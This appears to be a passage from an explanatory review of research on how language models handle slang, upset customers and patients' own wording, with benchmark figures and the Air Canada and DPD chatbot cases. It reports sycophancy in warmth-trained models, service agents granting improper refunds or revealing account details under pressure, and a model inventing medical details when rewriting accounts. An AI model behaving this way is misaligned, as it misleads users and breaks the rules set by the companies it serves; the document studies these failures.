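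Many of the expressions depend on Chinese sounds or characters, such as "886", which sounds like "bye-bye". The two types closest to English slang gave these results:

| Task | GPT-5.1 | Kimi-K2.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define a newly coined word | 49.1% | 66.1% | 87.0% |
| Define the new meaning of an old word | 54.9% | 67.1% | 83.0% |
| Find the sentence that uses an old word in its new meaning | 96.5% | 97.8% | Not tested |

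The near-perfect scores in the last row are weak evidence that the models knew the new meanings. The other three sentences in each question used the word in its ordinary sense, so a model could find the odd one out without knowing the new meaning. In one question, three sentences were about keeping fish and one was about someone flirting with several people at once. Still, a service chatbot that only noticed that "iced" didn't fit its usual meaning could ask the driver what happened, which would be useful.

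Zhao and colleagues also retested GPT-5.1, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 1,058 expressions that all three had failed to define. Given one example sentence per expression, the models defined 37% to 50% of them, and given three, 53% to 67%. A language model that had seen the definitions wrote these sentences, so they were probably clearer than most customers' messages.

Real posts were less helpful in an earlier study. For *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 1,127 Chinese buzzwords with an average of 31 social media posts each. One was "gutlessness fee", meaning pay that doesn't make up for what people put up with at work. Some posts only asked what the term meant, which doesn't help a model infer its meaning.

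Huang and colleagues sorted the buzzwords by whether each model could define them unaided, then scored the accuracy of its definitions from 1 to 5. For terms GPT-4o couldn't define, its average score rose from 1.55 without posts to 2.71 with posts and the best prompting method. For terms it already knew, the same method gave 3.75. They conclude that models rely too much on having seen a term before. That's plausible, but their "unseen" group may also include terms that were in the training data but are harder to define, which would exaggerate the difference.

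A service chatbot usually has one message to learn from, rather than 31 posts. But it only has to work out what the customer wants, not produce a dictionary definition, and it can use the account records or ask.

### Invented slang in posts about opioids

It's hard to prove that a word was absent from a model's training data, so researchers can make up slang instead. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (Carpenter, Samori and colleagues, 2026) uses made-up slang to test the objection that models can't recognise slang they haven't seen.

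The researchers chose eight terms that can refer to opioids or to something else, such as "smack", "blues" and "tar". For each term, they collected ten tweets about opioids and ten about other things, for a total of 160. They then replaced each term with the name of a Pokémon. GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to reason step by step about whether each tweet referred to opioid use, then answer yes, no or unsure.

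With the original words, the four models classified 90% to 100% of the tweets correctly. With the Pokémon names, their average accuracy fell to 78.4%. Precision, the share of flagged tweets that were about opioids, averaged 98.1%. Recall, the share of opioid tweets that the models found, averaged 58.7%. A typical model therefore found about 47 of the 80 opioid tweets and raised one false alarm. A word list from the US Drug Enforcement Administration found 10% of the altered opioid tweets.

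So a model can sometimes understand a message despite slang it hasn't seen. In more than half the tweets about opioids, the rest of the text was enough to identify the subject. But the question told the models which subject to look for, which made the task easier. Pokémon names are also familiar words, so the experiment tests old words with new meanings more than new spellings.

A service chatbot's narrow subject helps it in a similar way. A charging company's customers mostly write about charging, which makes some readings of "iced" more likely than others. But the chatbot has to choose among many possible needs, while the models in this experiment only had to decide whether a tweet was about opioids. The company could run the same kind of test by replacing the slang in its old messages with invented words and checking whether the chatbot still does the right thing.

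The models mostly treated the tweets they didn't understand as irrelevant. A chatbot might do the same with part of a customer's message, and this would leave no obvious error in the log.

### Recognising a casual tone

Models also seem to represent informality separately from particular slang words, at least in part. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, examined the inside of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from 2024. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, here 131,072 at each of two depths in the model. The researchers collected sentences in English, Hebrew and Russian in which the same word appeared literally or as slang, as in "before I'm sick" and "they look sick!" For each feature, they then calculated

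Δ = P(feature is active, given slang) − P(feature is active, given literal use).

A large Δ means the feature responds more often to the slang sense than to the literal one. Most of the top 100 features in each language were specific to one or two languages, but nine at one depth and ten at the other were in the top 100 for all three. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was less than one feature and the largest was seven.

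Adding the ten shared features to the model's activity while it wrote also made the text more casual, and subtracting them made it more formal. In six other languages, including Japanese and Amharic, the average formality score fell from 0.55 with the features subtracted to 0.25 with them added, on a scale where 1 is very formal. GPT-4o-mini gave these scores, which agreed only moderately with human ratings in the four languages that people checked.

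Kialy and colleagues point out that slang and literal uses also differ in meaning and emotion, so the features may not represent informality alone. Still, their results suggest that a model could pick up a customer's casual tone without understanding every word, so a relaxed, friendly reply is weak evidence that the chatbot interpreted "iced" correctly.

### Should the chatbot use slang too?

A chatbot can understand slang without using it, and using it has its own risks. Slang generated by models also differs from human slang. Wu and Sun had GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B generate 58,197 slang usages and compared them with entries in the dictionary. The dictionary contained a fairly even mix of new words and reused ones, but both models invented words much more often than they reused them. Human slang was often about sex, money and people. GPT-4o's definitions were more often about energy, excitement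 and laughter, possibly because its developers had trained it to avoid offensive topics.

The prompts asked for novel slang, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4o would invent words in an ordinary reply. But a company that tells its chatbot to "sound young" is making a similar request, and a cheerful made-up word would be inappropriate in a reply to a customer who has paid twice for one order.

A model can misread even real slang, because the same phrase may be praise or mockery. *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) collected 100 expressions that people born since 2010 use online. "Let him cook" encourages a skilled player in one gaming chat and mocks someone who is about to lose in another. "You ate that up" is praise when posted under a friend's drawings, but adding "ig" (I guess) and a skull emoji makes it an insult.

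The study compared GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 with 24 people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators, and found significant gaps in the models' understanding. Mehta had the advantage of belonging to the same generation as the young participants, as she was about to start ninth grade, according to 404 Media's *AI Models and Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’*.

If a customer fixes a router after several attempts and the chatbot replies "you ate that up", the customer could take it as congratulations or a sneer. "Nice work, you're back online" is friendly enough and much harder to misread. Neither Wu and Sun nor Mehta and Giunchiglia asked customers how they would take a slang reply like this, so a company that wants its chatbot to use slang should ask its own customers.

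### Which mistakes matter to the customer?

Many slang errors in customer service do no harm. In the slang message about order 4471, the agent could ignore "yo" and "thats wild" and still issue the refund. Misreading "iced" is worse, because the company sends an engineer to a working charger and leaves the van blocking it.

Missing the urgency of a message can be dangerous. In some bars, a customer who feels unsafe can order an "angel shot" to ask for help. One model in the NEO-BENCH tests defined it as a cocktail of whiskey and cream. An ordering bot that made the same mistake would treat the request as a drink order and not alert staff.

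Automatic moderation can also make the opposite mistake and block an innocent customer. "Fenty" can refer to fentanyl, but it's also a make-up brand, so a cosmetics shop can't treat every mention as a drug reference. Carpenter and colleagues found 5,895 tweets containing "smack" in a one-month sample, and only 28 were about opioids, so a filter that flagged the word would have been wrong more than 99% of the time.

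Language models did much better with the same tweets, though some flagged many more than others. GPT-5 flagged 30, of which 25 were about opioids and five were unclear even to the human who labelled them. Gemini 2.5 Pro found two more opioid tweets, but it flagged 72 in all, including 20 that had nothing to do with opioids.

GPT-4's content filter also blocked 267 of the "smack" tweets, none of which was clearly about opioids. Most of the tweets blocked in the study were violent, sexual or otherwise offensive, so the filter may have been working as intended. But a customer who swears about a lost parcel still needs an answer, so a company should check what its chatbot does when a filter blocks a message.

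Some benchmark errors would make no difference to a customer. Kimi-K2.5 correctly explained that "3q" sounds like "thank you". When Zhao and colleagues asked for the original phrase, it gave the Chinese for "thank you" instead of the English, and they marked the answer wrong. A chatbot could reply well with either reading of "3q". The exact form matters only if another part of the system depends on it, such as a search that matches literal characters.

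## Does an upset customer get a worse answer?

An upset customer can get a worse answer in four ways. The reply may contain more mistakes, agree with the customer's false belief, or grant something the company's rules forbid. It may also be correct but leave the customer angrier. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a chatbot trained to comfort people may calm an upset customer but make more false statements.

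In the experiments so far, emotional words alone have had little effect on accuracy. Training a model to sound warm lowers accuracy more, particularly when the user is sad. Service agents break rules in customers' favour surprisingly often, but they do this for polite customers too, so it's unclear how much a customer's anger increases the rate.

### Does an emotional sentence make the answer less accurate?

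The simplest way to test this is to add emotion to a question and change nothing else. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* by placing a short emotional sentence before each question. GPT-4o wrote the sentences for six emotions: happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise. One angry sentence was "I am absolutely furious about this situation!"

The questions came from six benchmarks covering school mathematics, difficult general reasoning, medical exams, reading comprehension, common sense and social situations. Three open models from 2024 and 2025 answered them: Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

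Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. Mathematics and medical scores changed least, and common-sense scores tended to drop slightly. Results varied most on questions about social situations, which ask about people's motives and feelings. Even on these questions, the same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's.

On the medical questions, strengthening the emotion, for example from "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry", lowered accuracy only slightly further. Qwen3-14B did about as well on 250 medical questions when four graduate students wrote the emotional sentences as when GPT-4o wrote them.

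Zhao and colleagues also trained a small model to pick the most helpful emotion for each question. On five benchmarks, its choices did at least as well as the average of the six fixed emotions, so some of the small gains and losses were probably more than noise. But a company can't choose its customers' moods, so the method has little direct use in customer service.

Adding an angry sentence to a neutral message is a weak test of how a model handles real anger, because the model can ignore that sentence. If you remove the first sentence from "I am absolutely furious! You charged me twice for order 4471. Please refund the second payment.", the rest is still a complete request. Real anger can change which facts a message contains and how clearly it states the request. The customer who was writing for the third time never used the word "refund" and wrote "Fix it today" instead.

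In a test closer to this, Zhao and colleagues rewrote the mathematics questions in each emotional style and gave them to the three models above and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the four models, in percentage points.

| Emotion | Sentence added before the question | Whole question rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| Anger | −0.6 | −2.0 |
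| Sadness | −0.1 | −3.1 |
| Disgust | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| Fear | −0.4 | −3.3 |
| Surprise | −0.5 | −7.4 |

Angry rewrites lowered accuracy about three times as much as angry sentences did. But happy rewrites lowered it almost as much as angry ones, so most of the loss probably came from the rewriting rather than the anger. The comparison doesn't include a neutral rewrite, which would have settled this. Rewrites expressing surprise lowered accuracy much more than the others, possibly because some of them obscured the problem itself.

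### What else changes when a customer is angry?

In customer service, unlike in an exam, the agent has to get information from the customer and then act. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, emotionally charged requests lowered gpt-5.6-terra's score on one of two agent benchmarks, though the evidence was weak. In an older experiment, *ECom-Bench*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025) separated anger from impatience and vagueness, which often come with it. They had GPT-4o handle 20 online shopping tasks for simulated customers who were calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague.

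Among customers who were patient and wrote clearly, the agent succeeded with 58.3% of the calm ones and 55.0% of the angry ones, a difference of about two conversations in 60. Averaged over all combinations of these traits, anger lowered the success rate by about 2 percentage points, impatience by 6 and vagueness by 8.

Impatient customers tended to leave before they had given the agent the information it needed, and vague ones didn't give it the search terms it needed. Wang and colleagues also report that anger could lead the agent to invent an answer instead of using a tool, but they tested too few tasks to show how often this happens. The researchers also picked tasks on which the customer's personality mattered a lot, so the effects on ordinary tasks may be smaller.

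These results suggest that a company should worry less about angry words than about the missing details and impatience that come with them. The agent can avoid much of the problem by looking up the order itself instead of asking the customer three questions.

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, October 2026), a much larger test, also points to ordinary mistakes in understanding and carrying out requests. It has 580 tasks in ten areas, including airlines, banking and telephone service. Each simulated customer had one of 22 emotions, from exasperation to relief, and could leave if the conversation went badly. The researchers sorted the faults in 6,961 failed conversations. Misunderstanding the request or a tool's result accounted for 15.9% of the faults, and taking actions in the wrong order accounted for 13.7%. Ignoring the customer's need for reassurance accounted for less than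 1.7% in every area.

So the agents rarely failed by neglecting the customer's emotions. But most of the eight models in this analysis were small, and small models make more basic errors. One language model, Qwen3-235B, both played the customers and classified the faults, and it may have been poor at recognizing emotional neglect.

The main results cover only emotional customers, so they can't show how much emotion contributed to the failures. The scores also depend on which model plays the customer. GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, completed 51.9% of the tasks when Qwen3-235B played the customer and 78.6% when GLM-5.2 did.

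### Does a warmer chatbot agree with more false beliefs?

A company might respond to upset customers by making its chatbot sound more caring. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how this affects the answers in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, where sycophancy means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer, with more empathy and validation but the same content. They then fine-tuned five models from 2024 on the rewrites: GPT-4o, two versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small.

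The original and warm versions answered questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, the warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often. The original versions' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the average relative increase was about 60%. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, presumably for the worst-affected models and conditions.

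Ibrahim and colleagues then added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions. In the paper's example, a user mentions feeling down, asks whether the Earth is flat, and adds that they think it is. The original model kindly corrects the user, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
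|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and any of three emotions | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

When users expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew by 60%, but anger didn't change it significantly. So a customer who writes "I'm so stressed about this" may be more likely to get a wrong answer from a warm chatbot than one who writes angrily in capitals. The original models also made more errors when users stated false beliefs, so a company can't avoid the problem just by choosing not to make its model warmer.

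The warmth itself seems to have caused most of the increase in errors. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, the change in error rate ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. The warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

Standard tests would probably have missed the change. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on one of the tests. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did.

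Many companies set a chatbot's tone with written instructions rather than fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of the models such instructions and found that accuracy fell, though by less and less consistently than after fine-tuning. When users stated a false belief, accuracy fell by as much as 14 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 12 points for Llama 3.1 70B. A company that tells its chatbot to "be warm and empathetic" should therefore test the chatbot's accuracy before and after adding that instruction.

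*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* first reported these results in 2025, and the models it tested are now well behind the best. Its questions were also not about orders or refunds. A company whose chatbot answers from retrieved documents might see smaller losses in accuracy, because the model is given the correct answer, but this is a guess that still needs testing.

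### How to sound caring and still correct the customer

People often soften the truth to protect a relationship, and language models learn from what people write. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this may explain why warm replies contain more errors. Another possible cause is that the people who rate replies during training reward warmth even when the answer is wrong. Either way, a model may have learned to avoid contradicting someone who is upset.

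Suppose a shop has cut its return period from 30 days to 14. A customer writes, "I've had an awful month and only just opened the box. I've still got 30 days to return it, right?" A chatbot designed to sound warm might reply, "Of course, you have plenty of time!" The reply reassures the customer, but it is wrong, and the warehouse later rejects the parcel.

The reply can accept the customer's feelings without accepting the claim about the return period, as in "I'm sorry you've had such a hard month. The return period is now 14 days, so I can't accept a return, but I can check whether the warranty covers any fault." Phrases such as "you're right" and "I completely understand" can seem to accept both. The chatbot can safely say "You're right to be annoyed about the wait" if the customer did wait, but it needs to check whether the fee was wrong before saying "You're right, we shouldn't have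 charged that fee."

Ibrahim and colleagues propose training models on replies that disagree warmly, such as those skilled therapists give. They consider it an open question whether this would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

### How often do agents bend the rules?

A customer who pleads or threatens usually wants something, so an agent may give in on money as well as facts. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the records of a widely used airline service test taken by 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

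The researchers had to repair the test before they could count broken rules, because 25 of its 50 tasks contained errors or ambiguities, including answer keys that contradicted the airline's stated policy. Without those 25 tasks, the average score for completing a task five times in a row rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer kept pressing for an exception, and a language model checked whether the agent then granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, did so about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two had similar overall scores, so a company that compared only completed tasks would have missed this difference.

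Newer agents also break rules for customers who are neither angry nor persistent. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) includes a customer who politely asks for compensation for a cancelled flight. The airline's rule allows compensation only if the airline gave less than 72 hours' notice, and this customer had five days. Agents paid in 27 of 36 attempts, always in their first turn. The agent's instructions contained the rule in 31 of those 36 attempts, and it still paid in 23 of the 31. In another case, a man asked for a family exception on his sister's booking, and agents gave a refund in 34 of 36 attempts.

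These results make it hard to interpret tests that use only angry customers, because an agent that pays an ineligible angry customer might well have paid a calm one too. Singh and colleagues found that even the stronger models violated policy very often with emotional customers. The rates reached about 67% in online healthcare and 91% in telephone service for some emotions, but there is no matching rate for calm customers to compare them with.

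Revealing information before completing the required checks made up 11.9% of all faults in telephone service. This is more serious than giving an undeserved voucher, because the person demanding an answer may not be the account holder.

Agents also try to settle complaints with compensation before they understand them. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* simulated complaints based on real ones posted on X, with the customer revealing the details gradually. Qwen3-32B offered compensation in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had told less than a fifth of the story. GPT-4o mini did so in 63% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model, in 31%.

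The same study found that some agents also conceded too much to highly aggressive customers and were too passive with quiet ones. The scenarios didn't include full company policies, so these findings show poor judgement rather than rule-breaking.

Larger offers didn't mean better service. Qwen3-32B offered about 40% more money than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but scored lower on complaint handling. Written procedures helped more, raising GPT-5's average score from 3.45 to 3.92 out of 5 while its average offer stayed about the same.

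Real customers may put more pressure on agents than these tests do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers were more uniformly polite than real ones and used less accusatory language. A company can build the rule into its software, so that the payment tool checks the notice period itself and blocks an improper payment no matter what the customer writes.

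### When a correct answer makes the customer angrier

A model can be right to refuse an exception and still handle the conversation badly. *EIBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who wants a full refund 35 days after a purchase, when the limit is 14 days, and threatens to leave bad reviews. One model repeated the policy in every reply, and the customer ended up more upset than at the start. After extra training, the model acknowledged the customer's feelings, asked what was really wrong, and offered a solution within the policy, which the customer accepted.

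This is a single example with an artificial customer, but it shows that a company can follow a rule and still do more for the customer than repeat it. The first model applied the policy correctly but left the customer's problem unsolved.

Elizabeth Han of McGill University studied customer service chatbots that express positive emotion. Delve's *Why Friendly AI Chatbots Don’t Always Deliver Five-Star Customer Service* explains that customers tend to rate cheerful human employees more highly, but that this benefit disappeared with chatbots because many people don't expect a machine to have feelings and find it jarring when one seems to. The effect varied with people's expectations.

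Han's research was about cheerfulness, not sympathy, so it doesn't show that a chatbot should never apologise. But a customer who has paid twice for one order is unlikely to appreciate "I'm so excited to help you today!"

Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022), in *Blame the Bot*, studied angry customers using records from a telecommunications company and four experiments. Customers who were already angry were less satisfied when the chatbot seemed more human, for example because it had a name and a face. They also thought less of the company and were less inclined to buy from it again. The researchers found no such harm among customers who weren't angry. They argue that a human-like chatbot raises expectations about what it can do, and angry customers react badly when it falls short.

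QUT's *Chatbots cost-effective but can create customer fury* describes a study of chatbot failures by Paula Dootson and Yu-Shan Huang. Customers were more likely to become aggressive if they learned only after the failure that a human agent could help. Dootson recommends mentioning this option early in the conversation.

The exception was customers who felt they were taking an active part in the service, who reacted more aggressively when the offer of a human agent came early. The researchers suggest that these customers value personal contact, so they take an early offer as a sign that the company had staff available but chose to start with a machine. A company could test both timings, since its customers may differ from the study's participants.

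All three projects studied how people reacted to earlier chatbots. Current models converse much better, so customers may expect more of them. It's unclear whether that makes a human-like manner safer or riskier.

Expressing sympathy can also make an agent less effective. Singh and colleagues found that agents that expressed empathy asked more follow-up questions. Empathy was associated with slightly higher success for some sad customers, but with lower success for most groups of models when the customer was afraid. This doesn't prove that empathy did harm, because the agents may have shown more of it in conversations that were already going badly. Still, a customer writing for the third time probably doesn't want to read two sentences of sympathy and then be asked for the order number.

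A reply such as "I'm sorry you've had to write three times. I've refunded the second payment" acknowledges the wait and solves the problem, provided the agent has issued the refund. A chatbot shouldn't treat messages that hint at danger as ordinary complaints, because they need a different response.

### What do the Air Canada and DPD cases show?

An Air Canada case often comes up in discussions of chatbots and upset customers. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the airline's chatbot to look for a flight after the death of a grandmother. The chatbot wrote that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after the trip.

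Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but Air Canada refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled in February 2024 that the airline had been negligent and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The tribunal also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

The case shows that a company may have to pay for what its chatbot tells a customer, even if the correct information is elsewhere on its website. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but companies have good reason to take it seriously. The case doesn't show that grief caused the mistake, since a calm traveller who asked about bereavement fares might have received the same reply. It also isn't evidence about language models, because the conversation took place just before ChatGPT's release and the tribunal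 had no information about how the chatbot worked.

The second incident involved the parcel company DPD. In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp tried to find a missing parcel through its chatbot, which could neither help him nor connect him to a person. He then experimented with the chatbot, and at his request it swore and wrote a poem about how useless it was. DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the part of the chatbot that used AI.

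The DPD customer was clearly frustrated, partly by the lack of a human agent. But the chatbot swore because he asked it to, and it might have done the same for someone who wasn't upset. The incident shows that DPD hadn't adequately limited what its chatbot could write. To learn whether his frustration affected its answers, someone would have had to send the same requests in a cheerful tone before DPD switched it off.

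## Does a patient's own wording change the medical answer?

A patient's wording can change the answer, but the effect depends on the model and on whether it already has the facts. Small open models made about a quarter more errors when patients told their stories in their own words. Wording hardly changed the diagnoses of the strongest models of late 2026 when they received complete records of common conditions.

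Health services provide unusually clear evidence on how wording affects a model's answers, because researchers can reword a medical question while keeping the facts. Exam questions have known answers, and doctors can check that a reworded version keeps every symptom. In a shop, an angry message often contains different facts from a calm one, and people can disagree about what makes a good reply. A wrong medical answer can also do far more harm than a voucher given by mistake.

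Medical models show the same mismatch between training and use as customer-service models. Abinitha Gourabathina, a researcher at MIT, told MIT News that developers often train and test models on exam questions, but people then use them for quite different tasks, such as judging how serious a case is.

### A thousand exam cases in three voices

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to retell 1,000 cases from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, in three voices. The clinical voice is the third-person prose of a case report. In the socioeconomic voice, patients describe their symptoms alongside worries about money and work. In the cultural voice, they talk about family and tradition and describe their bodies in metaphors. An automatic audit rejected retellings that lost a fact. Three physicians then read 300 of the retellings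 and found no missing or altered facts.

Twelve open models of 3 to 24 billion parameters answered the exam's four-option questions. They got 63.5% right in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% in the cultural voice. On average, they gave 26% more wrong answers in the two patient voices than in the clinical voice, and every model did worse with both. Larger models were more accurate, but their accuracy dropped about as much as smaller models' did. Medical training didn't reliably help either, since MedGemma 4B, a medical model, had the second-largest drop.

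In one case, a 53-year-old shopkeeper has become rude to customers, mismanages his money and can't find the names of things. He has also accused a customer of black magic. The right answer is Pick's disease, a dementia that changes behaviour and language. The clinical version says he denies hallucinations, and 8 of the 11 models in this analysis chose Pick's disease. In the cultural version he says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," and 8 of the 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes visual hallucinations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models read the metaphor as a symptom.

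The socioeconomic version casts doubt on this explanation. The shopkeeper in that version says he "ain't seeing things", and the text ends with the complete original case, which also rules out hallucinations. Eight of the 11 models still chose Lewy body dementia.

The clinical version may have made the question easier. The original describes the man as rude to customers, while the clinical version calls this "social disinhibition", a textbook sign of Pick's disease. Some of the difference may therefore come from technical terms that suggest the right diagnosis, rather than from misleading metaphors.

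### Was it really the voice?

The patients' versions differed from the clinical ones in length and content as well as voice. They were 261 and 301 words long, compared with 117 for the clinical ones. Only about half gave the patient's age in numbers, and most added some medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues checked whether these differences explained the gap between the clinical voice and the average of the two patient voices.

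| Cases compared | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All cases | 9.6 |
| Shorter half of the retellings | 9.4 |
| Longer half of the retellings | 9.8 |
| Both patient versions give the age in numbers | 8.5 |
| Neither patient version adds more than one relevant detail | 9.4 |
| Age in numbers and no more than one added detail | 6.5 |
| Socioeconomic versions that include the full original case | 6.8 |

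The last two rows cover only 106 and 84 cases, so their gaps are uncertain, but neither is close to zero. Missing ages explain a little of the effect, and length and added details explain almost none.

The researchers couldn't rule out that their text-generation settings affected the results. They generated the clinical versions at a temperature of 0.25 and the patient versions at 0.90. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are, so the patient versions may be harder to follow for reasons unrelated to voice. Testing this would require neutral versions generated at the higher temperature and of similar length. Singh and colleagues therefore claim only that models are sensitive to these particular retellings.

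The retellings may also differ from how patients talk. In the cultural version, the shopkeeper says that the names of things "hide from my tongue like shy birds in a thicket", which few people would say.

### Rewriting the patient's account before answering

Singh and colleagues tried several ways to narrow the gap. The table leaves out one medical model that couldn't follow the rewriting instructions.

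| Method | Clinical voice: correct | Patient voices: correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's voice | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning with that instruction | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Fill in a form, then answer from it | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Rewrite as a clinical case, then answer from it | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

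Telling a model to ignore the patient's voice didn't help patients. It narrowed the gap only by making the clinical answers worse.

With the rewriting method, the model first rewrites the patient's account as a clinical case. It must keep every number and symptom, including symptoms the patient denies, but drop money worries, emotion and metaphor. The same model then answers from the rewrite alone. This halved the gap and raised accuracy in the patient voices by 3.9 percentage points.

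But step-by-step reasoning improved answers to patients' wording as much as rewriting did. The gap between patient and clinical wording stayed wide only because reasoning also improved answers to clinically worded questions. On these figures, a service that hears only from patients would have no reason to prefer rewriting. The researchers suggest testing the two methods together next, since the combination might work better.

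Some of the benefit of rewriting also came from a clearer question. In the second step, the model was given the exam's own question, while the patients' versions often ended with something like "What's going on with me?" When both patient versions already contained the exam question, rewriting narrowed the gap by 3.3 points, compared with 5.6 in the other cases.

The form, which had fields for symptoms, test results and medicines, narrowed the gap as much as rewriting did, but it made answers worse in every voice. It kept about 73% of the facts in the patients' accounts, while the rewrites kept 81% to 84%. A company that reduces each message to an order number and a type of problem could lose facts in the same way.

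The model also invented details when it rewrote patients' accounts. About a third of the rewritten accounts gave a numerical age that the patient hadn't stated, typically off by eight years. In 29% of the socioeconomic rewrites and 19% of the cultural ones, the model added a vital sign, test result or dose that wasn't in the original account. Each medically relevant addition lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point.

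In customer service, a made-up order number would be worse than a missing one, because the agent would have no reason to ask for the correct number. Zhang and Yu also found that rewriting customers' messages slightly lowered the accuracy of Amazon's intent classifier. A company that tries this method should keep the original message available and reject any number in the rewrite that the customer didn't give.

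### Typos, capitals and dramatic wording

Much smaller changes could also alter the medical advice older models gave. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed about 200 patient messages in nine ways, including typos, extra spaces, capitals and "colorful" wording that made the patient sound more dramatic. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med then gave advice in response.

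Models can give different advice even when nobody changes the message. The researchers therefore compared each altered message with repeated runs of the original:

shift = P(advice differs between the original and altered message) − P(advice differs between two runs of the original).

On whether the patient could manage at home, the shift averaged 7.3 percentage points. It was 12.9 points for dramatic wording, 7.0 for typos and 5.4 for capitals. The models also wrongly recommended home care more often, by 4.1 points on average. Overall accuracy didn't change, presumably because other errors became rarer, so a test that measured only accuracy would have missed the increase. Wrongly telling someone to stay at home is usually worse than suggesting an unnecessary appointment, especially in an emergency.

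The researchers also altered 1,333 exam cases in seven ways, and each change lowered diagnostic accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Adding extra spaces lowered accuracy about as much as swapping the patient's gender, which suggests the models were fragile in general rather than bad at handling any one style. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones.

Wording might affect human readers too. For *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students and four similar models gave advice on 800 original and altered case descriptions. The researchers conclude that style and gender cues affect models more than people, but their measure doesn't fully support this. They used mutual information, which measures how well the decision on the original case predicts the decision on the altered one:

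MI = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

where a and b are the yes-or-no decisions on the two versions, and the sum covers all four combinations. The models almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended tests or other resources. If a model answered "no" to every case in both versions, wording would have had no effect on it, but its MI would be 0 because there would be no variation to predict. Someone who answered "yes" to 40% of cases and was equally consistent would score 0.67. The models' low scores may therefore partly reflect how rarely their answers varied.

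The results for AI-written summaries are clearer. GPT-4 turned cases into simulated conversations with a doctor and then summarised what the patient had said. The students recommended home care over 30% more often after reading these summaries than after reading the original cases, while the models' average recommendations hardly changed. The researchers didn't measure which decisions were correct. Still, a company that gives human operators AI-written summaries should check whether the operators would make the same decisions from the customer's own words.

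### When the model already has the facts

When models received good evidence along with the question, they answered plainly worded questions about as consistently as technical ones. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *This Treatment Works, Right?* by giving eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions about treatments and summaries of the relevant trials.

Leading questions had more effect. When the researchers asked the same question twice, the two answers reached the same conclusion 76.2% of the time. When they asked both whether a treatment worked and whether it didn't work, the answers agreed 72.0% of the time. Agreement fell by 3 points for single questions and by nearly 8 points in conversations where the user kept pressing one view. A shop could test for this by comparing the answers to "I can still return this, right?" and "I can't return this any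 more, right?" Experts chose the documents in this study, so it doesn't show whether plain wording makes a search miss the right ones.

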